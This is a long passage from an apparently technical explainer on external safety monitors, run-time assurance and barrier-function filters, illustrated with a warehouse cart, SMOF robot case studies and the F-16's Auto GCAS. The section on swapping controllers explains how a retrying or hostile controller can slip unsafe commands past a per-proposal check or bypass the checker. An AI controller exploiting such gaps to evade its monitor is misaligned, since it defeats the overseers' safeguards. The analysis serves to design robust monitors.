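|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Image appearance | 20% | 19% |
| Internal activations | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The appearance monitor did hardly better than rejecting a fifth of the images at random. The monitor of internal activations caught about as many errors with far fewer false alarms. All three monitors together caught nearly half the errors but also rejected 39% of the good images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too much for safety-critical use.

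The appearance monitor was more effective on images the researchers had deliberately corrupted. With mild random noise, the network was wrong on 32% of the images, and the monitor caught practically all of these errors, but it rejected 99.8% of all images, including many the network had got right. With a mild frosted-glass blur, it caught only about a fifth of the errors.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports a similar gap for a network that detects people. Each monitor discarded the images it classified as unsafe, using a threshold set to give a 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs. The researchers then counted how many of the people in the remaining images the network had found. They repeated the test with the same thresholds on six unfamiliar kinds of image, such as cartoons, sketches and scenes in bad weather.

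| Monitor | People found, ordinary photographs | People found, unfamiliar images (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Three novelty detectors | 65.1–65.5% | 29.8–32.8% |
| Monitor trained on the network's failures | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the novelty detectors barely helped, because the images with missed people were no more unusual than the others. The monitor in the last row learned from images labelled by whether the network had missed someone. It compares the network's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and warns when they disagree strongly. A simpler monitor that used the same labels but only DINO's features reached 69.1%, so the labels alone do not explain the success of the monitor in the last row.

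The results on unfamiliar images are much weaker. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for these, but its measurements show 34.2%. On sketches, two of the novelty detectors did better than the trained monitor, probably because in that case the unfamiliar style itself caused the network to fail.

If the cart's camera reports 64% of the people nearby and raises a false alarm in 5% of empty aisles, δ is 0.59 for a monitor that receives only these reports. By the bound from Wan and colleagues, the risk from a single image is then at least 0.36 at 95% usefulness. More images would help, but less than the same number of independent ones, because a worker half hidden behind a shelf in one image is usually still half hidden in the next.

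When a monitor correctly rejects the network's output, the system still needs a safe response. Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control to a human is hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction, and that emergency braking can be dangerous on a highway. Switching to a simpler controller works only if that controller does not depend on the faulty perception. The warehouse cart is an easier case because it can usually stop safely, so a false alarm does little more than delay it.

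## Designing an external safety monitor: margins, interventions and rules

The brake box has one sensor and one brake, so its designer has to find out which hazards it can handle at all and how early it must act. LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, developed a method for this called SMOF (Safety MOnitoring Framework). It is meant for monitors that are separate from the controller, and it has six steps:

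1. Analyse the machine's hazards and pick out those a monitor could prevent.
2. Turn each of these into an invariant over quantities the monitor can observe.
3. List the monitor's interventions and the conditions under which each one works.
4. Search for rules that assign an intervention to each dangerous situation, using a model checker.
5. Check that the rules for different invariants do not conflict.
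6. Implement the rules in the monitor.

According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, engineers usually write a monitor's safety rules ad hoc, and existing monitors can intervene in very few ways, such as by permanently cutting the power.

### From hazards to invariants

The hazard analysis uses HAZOP-UML, in which engineers draw each step of a mission in a diagram and combine it with guide words such as "no", "later" or "other than". Masson applied this to a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of runway lights at night. For the step "the operator loads the map", the guide word "other than" means that the operator loads the wrong map, which could lead the robot through a prohibited area.

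The diagrams contained 47 messages and 24 conditions, and applying the guide words to them produced 1,623 possible deviations. Of these, 226 made sense, and 97 of those could do harm. Those 97 involved ten hazards. The monitor could address four, five became operating rules (for example, the control tower has to confirm which runway the robot will check), and one had to be addressed in the mechanical design.

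Some hazards must be restated before a monitor can check them. If an aircraft has to make an emergency landing, the robot must be off the runway. The robot could drive itself away, but then its navigation, battery and motors would all have to be highly reliable. Masson instead has the operator fetch the robot, which requires knowing where it is. Since the robot regularly transmits its position, the invariant became "the robot must not move while communication is down". A monitor can easily check this, but not whether the operator will arrive in time.

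The cart's speed limit is already an invariant over a quantity the brake box measures. The rule about people from the previous section fails at this step because the box cannot observe people. Discovering this early is useful, while adding a sensor is still cheap.

### Safe, warning and catastrophic states

Machin, Dufossé and colleagues (2014), in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*, assume that violating an invariant causes immediate and irreversible damage. They call any state that violates the invariant catastrophic and divide the rest into warning states, where the monitor intervenes, and safe states, where it does not.

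Every path from a safe state to a catastrophic one must pass through a warning state. Otherwise, the cart could reach a catastrophic state before any rule applied. Speed is convenient here because a cart cannot get from 1.5 to 2.1 m/s without passing through the speeds in between. A band of speeds just below the limit can therefore serve as the warning state, provided the cart cannot cross it before the monitor reacts. The width of this band is the margin.

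A monitor cannot set a margin on a yes-or-no quantity. If a sensor reports only whether a robot's arm is folded or extended, the monitor gets no warning before the arm extends. It then needs a margin on some other quantity, or a way to keep the arm folded.

### The cart's margin

The size of the margin comes from a worst-case analysis of how quickly the machine can change and how slowly the monitor might react. Suppose that

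- the cart accelerates by at most 1.5 m/s²,
- sampling the speed, computing the response and engaging the brake take at most 0.2 seconds in total, and
- the speed sensor is wrong by at most 0.1 m/s.

In 0.2 seconds, the cart can gain 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 m/s. To protect the limit of 2.0 m/s, the box must therefore brake when the sensor shows

2.0 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.6 m/s

In the worst case, the sensor shows just under 1.6 while the cart is actually moving at almost 1.7. The cart then accelerates at its maximum rate and has almost reached 2.0 when the brake engages. From that moment, the brake must prevent any further acceleration, even if the motor is still driving the cart.

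The margin costs useful speed. The sensor can also read 0.1 m/s too high, so the box may brake at a true speed of 1.5, and the controller has to stay below that to be sure of avoiding interventions. The 60-metre aisle then takes at least 40 seconds instead of 30. (With these figures, the box would also have braked the crashed cart in the first section, which was rolling at 1.8 m/s. Leaving that cart alone would require a faster brake and a better sensor.)

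Small changes in the assumptions move the threshold considerably:

| Change | Box must brake at |
|---|---|
| None | 1.60 m/s |
| Delay of 0.1 s instead of 0.2 s | 1.75 m/s |
| Perfect speed sensor | 1.70 m/s |
| 10% downhill slope, which adds about 1 m/s² | 1.40 m/s |

If the designer had assumed a level floor and set the threshold to 1.6, the cart could reach about 2.2 m/s on the slope before the brake took hold.

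### Actions and interlocks

SMOF has two kinds of intervention. A safety action changes the machine's state, as braking does. An interlock, which Machin and colleagues call an inhibition, prevents a change, for example by locking the wheels of a stationary robot. The method assumes that interlocks work instantly, whereas actions may take time, and the margin has to cover that time.

The designer describes each intervention by its effect, which is the set of state transitions it removes, and its preconditions, which are the circumstances in which the designer can rely on that effect. Some preconditions concern the current state. For instance, a lock that keeps an arm from extending works only if the arm is folded. Others concern the previous state. The cart's brake is certain to keep the speed within the limit only if the speed has just crossed the threshold. If the cart had already been in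 the warning band for a while without braking, its speed might be 1.99 m/s, and a delay of 0.2 seconds would be too long.

Interventions can only remove transitions, so the model starts with everything the machine could physically do. Machin and colleagues make no assumption about the controller's behaviour. For example, a software bug that orders full acceleration needs no separate treatment, because the model already includes full acceleration.

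### Safety and permissiveness as formulas

A monitor that never released the brake would keep the cart below 2.0 m/s but make it useless. SMOF therefore also requires permissiveness, defined by the states the machine can still reach. An LTL formula describes one trace at a time, so it cannot express that something remains possible. SMOF instead uses computation tree logic (CTL), which considers all the ways a run could branch. In CTL, A means "on every possible path" and E means "on at least one path", while G and F still mean "always" and "eventually".

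Let *cata* be true in catastrophic states, and let *s* stand for any state that is not catastrophic. The requirements are:

- **Safety:** AG ¬*cata*. No path ever reaches a catastrophic state.
- **Simple permissiveness:** EF *s*, for every *s*. The machine can reach *s* from its initial state.
- **Universal permissiveness:** AG EF *s*, for every *s*. Whatever has happened so far, the machine can still reach *s*.

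The cart's model has three states: safe (below 1.6 m/s), warning (from 1.6 to 2.0) and catastrophic (above 2.0). We can use it to compare an ordinary brake, which the monitor releases once the cart has slowed down, with an emergency stop that stays engaged for good. A cart that has stopped for good is within the safe speed range but can never leave it, so it needs its own row:

| Current state | Possible next states, no monitor | With the ordinary brake | With the permanent stop |
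|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | safe, warning | safe, warning | safe, warning |
| Warning | safe, warning, catastrophic | safe, warning | warning, stopped |
| Stopped for good | – | – | stopped |

Both interventions remove the transition to the catastrophic state, so both satisfy the safety requirement. With the ordinary brake, the cart can slow down and speed up again any number of times. The two remaining states stay reachable from each other, so the brake satisfies universal permissiveness.

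With the permanent stop, the cart can reach the warning state once, so EF *warning* holds. After the stop, it can never reach that state again, so AG EF *warning* fails. The permanent stop therefore satisfies only simple permissiveness.

This result is right, but it depends on requiring that the cart be able to drive in the warning band, which nobody needs it to do. If the designer dropped that requirement and kept only AG EF *safe*, the permanent stop would pass, since standing still counts as driving below 1.6 m/s. A better requirement for a delivery cart is AG EF (*v* > 0), but the model must then distinguish standing from moving.

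Masson added a template to SMOF for defining requirements like this from the machine's actual tasks. LAAS-CNRS reports that this is very useful in practice, since the search often fails only because universal permissiveness is too strict a requirement.

### Searching for rules

A rule assigns one or more interventions to a warning state, and a strategy is a complete set of rules for one invariant. SMOF's search tool builds strategies rule by rule and uses the model checker NuSMV to test them against the formulas. The cart has one warning state and one intervention, so the only choice is whether to brake in that state.

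A factory robot by the company Kuka is a more interesting case. It consists of an arm on a mobile platform and shares its workspace with people. The platform avoids collisions by measuring the distance from its base to obstacles, so an arm that sticks out could hit someone. The invariant is that the arm must not extend beyond the platform while the platform drives faster than a limit *V*₀. Three speed ranges and two arm positions give six states, of which one is catastrophic and three are warning states. The monitor can brake and it can lock a folded arm. It could therefore do nothing, brake, lock or do both in each warning state, which makes 4³ = 64 candidate strategies. Machin and colleagues chose this one:

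| Speed | Arm | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Just below *V*₀ | extended | brake |
| Just below *V*₀ | folded | lock the arm |
| Above *V*₀ | folded | lock the arm |

The state in the second row needs a rule because the robot might exceed *V*₀ and extend its arm in the same step.

The tool abandons a branch of the search as soon as a check shows it is not worth exploring, so it doesn't have to test every candidate separately. It also has a faster mode that abandons more branches but may miss solutions. If a slower mode finds nothing, no solution exists for that model.

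### Checking the rules together

The designer models each invariant separately to keep the models small, so two strategies may conflict. Masson gives the example of a car that brakes when it gets too close to the car in front and speeds up when the car behind gets too close. If both cars are too close, the rules require it to brake and speed up at the same time.

To find such conflicts, the designer merges the models and their strategies and runs the model checker again. The model checker detects some conflicts automatically, because a machine that has to brake and accelerate at once has no next state. Others have no visible effect in the model, so the designer has to list the pairs of interventions that must not occur together. For each pair *i* and *j*, the model checker tests AG ¬(*i* ∧ *j*). It also tests permissiveness again, because an intervention for one invariant may block states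 that another model requires.

Machin and colleagues suggest that a runtime-verification tool could turn the finished rules into the monitor's code.

### Three industrial robots

LAAS-CNRS lists three industrial applications of SMOF: the Kuka robot, the Sterela robot and a livestock-feeding robot made by Kuhn. For the Kuka robot, *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) reports a hazard analysis with 100 potentially harmful deviations and 13 invariants, seven of which the monitor could handle. For the Sterela robot, the monitor handled four invariants, on speed, communication, prohibited zones and collisions. An earlier list in LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies* also includes falling, which Masson leaves to an operating rule. LAAS-CNRS gives no such figures for the Kuhn robot.

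For several invariants, the first model had no acceptable strategy:

| Invariant | Problem | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kuka: no fast driving with the arm extended | With braking alone, the robot could not drive fast even with the arm folded | Added the arm lock |
| Kuka: no fast driving with a box on the platform | With braking alone, the robot could not drive fast even without a box | Observed the gripper and assumed that only the arm loads boxes |
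| Kuka: no tilting of a gripped box beyond a set angle | The gripper could pick up a box when it was already tilted too far | Either exempted the storage area or added a gripper lock |
| Sterela: no entry into prohibited zones | A full stop left the robot stuck next to the zone | Accepted simple permissiveness, so a person has to move and restart the robot |
| Sterela: no collisions | Stopping near every obstacle prevented the robot from measuring lights | Added a laser sensor and a restriction on turning |

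If the robot never needs to drive faster than *V*₀, the designer can also solve the first problem by dropping the requirement that higher speeds remain reachable. Braking alone is then enough, and this is cheaper than building a reliable arm lock.

The second problem arose because the monitor cannot prevent a box from appearing on the platform, so the rule is unenforceable unless the robot always drives slowly. The deadline rule in an earlier section was unenforceable for the same reason. Once Machin and colleagues assumed that every box arrives in the gripper, the tool found 32 strategies, including one that uses only the brake. The robot can now drive fast when it is empty, but the monitor no longer covers the case where a worker ignores the rules and puts a box on the platform by hand.

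The tilted boxes have open tops, so parts can fall out. They would fall only a short distance in the storage area, so Kuka considered the exemption tolerable. Unlike the gripper lock, though, the exemption weakens the safety requirement.

The collision rule for the Sterela robot took the most work. The robot carries its light sensor on a support that sticks out to the right, 15 to 20 centimetres above the lights. Its two original lasers could not distinguish a light from a person, so a safe monitor would have had to stop the robot near both. A third laser, mounted on the support, solved this because it detects people but passes over the lights. The monitor now stops the robot when something tall comes close. When only a low object is near the support, the monitor prevents the robot from turning towards that object.

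In this design, the warning states are part of normal work. The monitor restricts steering the whole time the robot is measuring lights, whereas the cart's brake box should rarely act. The strategy also assumes that low obstacles do not move, no vehicles are on the runway, people approach at no more than 5 km/h, and the robot is not responsible for anyone who runs into it from behind.

Masson first modelled a single obstacle as a point, which gave 16 warning states, and found a solution. A more realistic model with five zones around the robot had 94 warning states and, with two interventions, 4⁹⁴ (about 4 × 10⁵⁶) candidate strategies. The thorough search did not finish in a reasonable time, and the fast one finished in four minutes without finding a strategy. Masson then adapted the simpler model's strategy by hand, and NuSMV confirmed that it was safe and universally permissive, which shows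 that checking a strategy can be feasible even when searching for one is not.

These cases are good evidence that SMOF reveals missing sensors and interventions before anyone builds the monitor, but weaker evidence of how well the finished monitors work, because most of the published results concern models. For example, Sterela was still designing its robot when Masson did the analysis.

### What the rules guarantee

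If a strategy passes the model checker, no path in the model leads to a catastrophic state, whatever the controller does. This also holds for the real machine if the model is correct, the sensors are adequate, the interventions work, and the monitor's own hardware and software are free of faults.

Omitting a real transition from the model is more dangerous than including an impossible one. The model checker may overlook a path to catastrophe if a real transition is missing, whereas impossible transitions leave the strategy safe but make the results on permissiveness unreliable. For example, the cart's model assumes that speed changes gradually, but a forklift that hit the cart from behind could push it from 1.5 to 2.3 m/s almost at once, and the brake box would have no time to respond.

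Machin and colleagues assume perfect sensors, so designers have to account for measurement error themselves. This is easy for wheel speed, because the error has a known limit that designers can include in the margin. Obstacle detection is much harder. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a conventional monitor for an autonomous car cannot at once be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and react to every real danger. A monitor that brakes for every laser reflection will brake for snowflakes. An algorithm can filter out the snow, but then engineers have to verify that it never filters out a pedestrian.

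The premise about interventions can fail gradually. Worn brake pads lengthen the delay or weaken the brake, which makes the 1.6 m/s threshold too high even though the rule and the sensor are unchanged. Somebody has to test the brake regularly to keep the premise true.

### When stopping does harm

Many monitors intervene mainly by shutting the machine down, which can make an accident worse. Masson cites a study by Malm and colleagues that found that most accidents between people and robots involve a person being crushed against an object. If the robot then stops in place, the person remains trapped. For example, a brake box that locked the cart's wheels could keep a worker pinned against a shelf.

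The search for rules would not reveal this problem, because catastrophic states in SMOF's models have no outgoing transitions. If a collision counts as catastrophic, the strategy contains no rules for what comes after it. The designer would need a separate invariant, such as a limit on how long the cart may press against something. The box would also need a contact sensor and a different intervention, such as releasing the brake or backing away a few centimetres. Backing away would be allowed only when nobody is behind the cart.

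Stopping can also be dangerous when the robot touches nothing. The Sterela robot blocks the runway if it stops there, which is acceptable only because the operator can find and remove it. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes an independent safety system that stops a nuclear inspection robot when it gets too close to an obstacle, and notes that the robot may stop in a hazardous place. The paper suggests storing waypoints that a separate, verified module could use to guide the robot back.

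A helicopter cannot safely switch off in flight. Masson describes a safety system by Arora and colleagues that instead chooses from a library of emergency trajectories computed before the flight. Engineers then have to certify the component that flies the chosen trajectory, but not the whole flight planner.

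## Backup controllers and command filters

The brake box cannot read or cancel a command, and the limiter stops working when the controller crashes. Another arrangement puts a separate checker between the controller and the motor drive, so that every command passes through it. The checker reads each command, measures the state of the machine, and replaces any command that is dangerous. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call this run-time assurance. Engineers in several fields have invented it independently, so it is also called safety filtering, sandboxing and active safety, among other names.

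The checker needs no information about how the controller works. The controller can therefore be a neural network, or even a person.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and others presented the Simplex architecture in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it runs. It has three parts:

- an **untrusted controller**, which does the normal work and may be too complex to verify,
- a **backup controller**, which performs worse but is simple enough to trust, and
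- a **switching rule**, which decides at each step which of the two controls the machine.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose we have a fast sorting program that we can't verify and a slow one that we have verified. We let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any items, and then check whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, no matter who or what does the first sort.

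Commands are harder to check than lists, because a speed command does not show whether it is right for the delivery. Simplex therefore checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe after the command, which is easier to determine. If it could, Simplex allows the command, however odd it looks.

The Boeing 777 has a similar design. Its normal flight controller is complex and optimised for many conditions. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

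The additional parts can fail too, and they make the system more expensive to build and certify. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against run-time assurance if a simple controller can do the whole job.

### States from which the backup can recover

A machine can satisfy its safety rule now and still be certain to break it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but no brake can prevent the crash.

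Let *C* be the set of states that satisfy the rule, and let *b*(*t*, *x*) be the state that the machine reaches if the backup takes over in state *x* and runs for *t* seconds. The recoverable states are

*S* = { *x* : *b*(*t*, *x*) ∈ *C* for all *t* ≥ 0 }

The switching rule predicts the state that the controller's command would lead to by the next check. If that state is in *S*, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup acts. A machine that starts in *S* stays there, because every accepted command leads to another recoverable state and the backup never leads out of *S*.

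The designer can calculate *S* in advance or have the checker simulate the backup while the machine runs. A calculated set makes each check fast, but for complex machines the calculation may be infeasible or produce a set that is much too small. A simulation only has to run until the machine reaches a state where it can safely stay, such as standing still for a cart or circling for an aeroplane. Its predictions become less accurate the further ahead it runs.

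Simulation also lets designers use a backup that nobody has verified. The checker stores the last recovery path that passed the test and follows it if the backup fails to find a new one. The designers then have to trust the simulation and the test instead of the backup.

### Stopping the cart before the wall

In the first section, the crashed controller left the cart rolling until it hit the end wall. Suppose the cart now has a checker with a distance sensor, and the backup simply brakes to a standstill. The cart moves at 2 m/s, the brake takes hold 0.2 seconds after the decision to use it, and it slows the cart by 2 m/s every second. The cart then needs

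2 × 0.2 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 m

to stop. At speed *v*, the distance is 0.2*v* + *v*²/4, so a cart moving at 1 m/s needs only 0.45 m. The recoverable states are those in which the wall is at least this far away.

The checker runs ten times a second, and the cart covers 0.2 m between checks. It therefore has to switch to the backup while more than 1.4 m remain:

| Distance to the wall | Distance at the next check if the cart keeps going | Checker's response to "continue at 2 m/s" |
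|---|---|---|
| 1.9 m | 1.7 m | accepts |
| 1.7 m | 1.5 m | accepts |
| 1.5 m | 1.3 m | rejects, backup brakes |

The cart stops 0.1 m before the wall. If the checker had waited one more step, the cart would have hit the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

A crashed controller sends no commands, so the checker also has to act when nothing arrives. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, De Niza, Andersson and Moreno add a timing enforcer. This small piece of verified code runs just before each deadline and sends a simple safe command if there is no other. They tested it on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence, with hovering as the safe command. Their own checker was the slow component in this test. It used a general-purpose logic solver and had no guaranteed maximum running time. Whenever the solver took too long, the timing enforcer kept the drone inside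 the fence. A command that arrives after the deadline needs a separate rule, because the controller calculated it from old sensor readings.

The designer also has to decide when the main controller regains control. If this happens as soon as the danger has passed, control may switch back and forth rapidly, which wears out the actuators. A latched system instead keeps the backup active until a separate condition holds, such as the cart having stopped or a person having inspected it.

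### Changing a command slightly

Simplex either accepts a command or ignores the controller altogether. A filter based on a control barrier function can instead make a small correction. Such a function *h* assigns a number to every state, which is at least 0 in the states where the machine should stay and negative elsewhere. If the state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u* under the command *u*, then, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out, *h* has to satisfy

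sup over *u* of ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)) for every state *x*

The expression after "sup" is the rate at which *h* changes. The function α is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. The condition therefore means that some available command always keeps *h* from falling faster than α(*h*). *h* may fall quickly far from the boundary but only slowly near it, and it may not fall at all when *h* = 0. The filter sends whichever command within this limit is closest to the controller's original command.

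On the cart, let the command be an acceleration *a*, and let *d* be the distance to the wall at the moment the command takes effect. A natural choice is *h* = *d* − *v*²/4, the distance that would be left over after full braking. It changes at the rate −*v* − *va*/2. With α(*h*) = 2*h*, the condition becomes

*a* ≤ 4*h*/*v* − 2

Suppose the controller wants to hold the speed at 2 m/s, so it asks for an acceleration of 0. The table compares what the two methods send if the cart is moving at 2 m/s at the given distance, ignoring the time between checks:

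| Distance to the wall now | *h* | Barrier filter (m/s²) | Simplex (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 m | 1.2 m | 0 | 0 |
| 2.2 m | 0.8 m | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1.9 m | 0.5 m | −1.0 | 0 |
| 1.4 m | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The filter starts to slow the cart at 2.4 m, a metre before Simplex has to act, and brakes gently at first. With α(*h*) = 4*h*, it would start at 1.9 m and brake harder. The designer can thus choose α to make the filter brake earlier and more gently or later and more abruptly.

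Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that uses such filters to let outside users control its robots over the internet. Verifying each user's code in advance would take too long, so the filter treats the code as a black box and changes commands only as much as needed to prevent collisions.

Full braking satisfies the cart's condition in every recoverable state, so the filter always has a command to send. When a machine has several safety conditions and limited motors, there may be no command that satisfies them all, as Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. They derive ways to check for this in advance for machines whose equations are linear.

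A filter can also prevent the machine from doing its job. According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a controller that reliably reaches its target on its own may no longer do so behind a filter, because the combination can have new resting points. For example, a cart carrying a box to a shelf behind a pillar might obey the safety rule but stop in front of the pillar and never deliver the box.

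### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, treating the pilot as the untrusted controller. The system, Auto GCAS, is meant for pilots who have lost consciousness or become disoriented and are flying an intact aircraft into the ground.

Auto GCAS's inputs include a digital terrain map and the aircraft's position. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery started now. When this path comes within a buffer of the terrain profile, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain. In the terms used above, Auto GCAS is a latched Simplex system that simulates its backup.

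In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Popular Science reports that in two of the incidents, pilots who had passed out woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. The Air Force Safety Center still credits the system with saving both. AFRL also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of deaths from flying an intact F-16 into the ground, which make up three quarters of all F-16 deaths. The saves show that the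 system works in real emergencies, but the 98% figure also depends on how it would perform in accidents it has not yet had to prevent.

The developers worried as much about unnecessary activations as about missed ones. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first among the requirements, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third.

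In 1995, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an automatic recovery would count as interference. Based on the results, they considered a recovery nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still succeed, because an alert pilot would have reacted earlier. For low-level flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers and less protection.

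In tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. This is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works, but planned fly-ups provide little information about how often the system would interrupt a pilot unnecessarily.

The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, as Aviation Week (2026) reports. Israel's F-16s are also due to get it, according to NEWSru.co.il (2026).

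### The standard for unmanned aircraft

ASTM International's standard F3269-21 describes a run-time assurance architecture for unmanned aircraft, which Schirmer, Torens and colleagues summarise in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*. A "complex function", such as a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. If a safety monitor detects a violation of a safety property, a switch hands control to a recovery function. The recovery function has to be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that its developers met an acceptable level of rigour. The standard also addresses whether the monitor, the recovery functions and the system as a whole cover all critical tasks.

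An aircraft may need several recovery functions, which can conflict. Suppose a drone is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the drone may leave the area while avoiding the ground. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that prevents both, but it would take longer to develop and cost more.

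The standard specifies what a monitor must achieve but not how to build it. Its first version was based on Simplex, and the second also allows other kinds of filter.

### Replacing the controller without repeating the safety argument

Developers often update learned controllers, so they want the safety argument to depend only on the checker and the backup controller. Wan and colleagues show that a common way of checking commands does not achieve this.

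Suppose a planner proposes routes past a worker, and a statistical test judges each route separately. The test wrongly accepts an unsafe route 5% of the time. If all the routes are unsafe and the planner keeps proposing new ones until the test accepts one, the probability that an unsafe route gets through within *n* tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, provided the errors are independent. The table also shows the two extremes of dependence:

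| Tries | Errors independent | Errors never coincide | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 5% |

This can happen with any planner that tries again after a rejection, as many do, even if the planner is not malicious.

The solution is to check all possible commands together by having the checker determine a set of permitted commands before each step. If the controller's proposal is in the set, the machine executes it, and otherwise the backup takes over. Call a command viable if it obeys the safety rule and leaves the backup able to keep obeying it. The checker fails at step *t* if its set contains a command that is not viable. Let α*ₜ* be an upper bound on the probability of failure at step *t*, whatever has happened before and whichever controller is running.

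Theorem 1 of Wan and colleagues has two parts, the first of which concerns a single step. For the worst possible controller, the probability that the machine executes a non-viable proposal equals the probability that the checker has failed. It cannot be higher, because the machine only executes proposals from the set, or lower, because a controller that knows everything could pick a non-viable command whenever the set contains one.

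The second part concerns a whole run of *T* steps:

P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α*_T* + η

where η is again the probability that the design-time safety argument does not hold. Nothing in this bound depends on the controller. It therefore stays the same if somebody replaces the controller, even in the middle of a run and even with a hostile one. A worse controller only makes the backup take over more often.

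Like the estimation errors in the section on hidden states, these probabilities add up over a long run. Simplex avoids this if its checker knows the exact state and follows a fixed rule. Every α*ₜ* is then 0, leaving only η, and a rejected proposal will be rejected again if it is repeated in the same state.

The theorem requires that the controller cannot bypass the checker. Suppose the controller can write directly to the motor drive with probability *p*. The probability that it executes a non-viable command is then at least *p* times the rate at which it chooses such commands, which nothing limits. A bypass can also be built into the checker. For example, a designer might waive the check when the controller reports high confidence, but a hostile controller could always report high confidence. However, letting the controller remove commands from the set is harmless.

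The certified backup is necessary because the set may be empty or may not contain the proposal. The machine still acts in either case, and its action counts as safe under the theorem only because the designers have shown in advance that the backup keeps the rule.

Checking sets is necessary to limit non-viable proposals for every possible controller, but it is not necessary to prevent every accident. A non-viable command is one the designers could not certify, and it may be harmless.

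### When the backup, the model or the state is uncertain

Without a backup, a checker may have nothing safe to send. If the cart's checker blocks the command "continue at 2 m/s", the drive keeps following the previous command, which was also 2 m/s. A barrier filter can work without a separate backup as long as a permitted command exists, but Hobbs and colleagues recommend having one in case none does. A backup is of limited use if it recovers too slowly. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing designs for not setting a deadline for the correction.

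A wrong model makes the checker switch at the wrong time. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels about half of the cart's braking, and the stopping distance grows from 1.4 to 2.4 m. A checker that assumes a level floor would still switch at 1.5 m from the wall, and the cart would hit it at about 1.3 m/s. Damage can also make the model wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine responds, so that a Simplex design made for the intact machine no longer works.

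Designers can allow for such errors by assuming a range of conditions. To be right on every slope up to 10%, the cart's checker must always leave 2.4 m, even on a level floor. The guarantee then holds only within that range. Without a model, the checker could still cap each command, as the limiter does, but it could not predict whether the cart can stop.

Uncertainty about the state also requires a larger margin. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 0.1 m, the checker has to leave 1.5 m instead of 1.4 m. If the sensors cannot distinguish a recoverable state from an unrecoverable one, the trade-off between risk and usefulness from the section on hidden states also applies.

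Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if a failed sensor corrupted its navigation data. It therefore monitors the systems it depends on and does not activate if one has failed, which leaves the pilot without protection until the fault is gone.

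## Independence: which controller faults each arrangement survives

The cart's limiter is a line of code in the program it checks, so a fault that breaks the program may break the limiter too. The brake box can survive such faults, which makes it worth having even though the limiter is exact and the brake box needs a margin and can only brake.

### Complete mediation and isolation

Schneider names two conditions that keep an enforcer intact. Complete mediation means that every relevant program action reaches the enforcer. Isolation means that the program cannot change the enforcer's rules or stored state.

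Without complete mediation, the enforcer works correctly but on an incomplete trace, as when the maintenance routine writes directly to the cart's motor drive. A filter added to make the enforcer faster can open a similar gap. The filter forwards only those actions that would change the automaton's state. For rules about memory access, the processor's protection hardware can do this filtering with almost no overhead. But a program that corrupts the filter can keep forbidden actions from reaching the enforcer.

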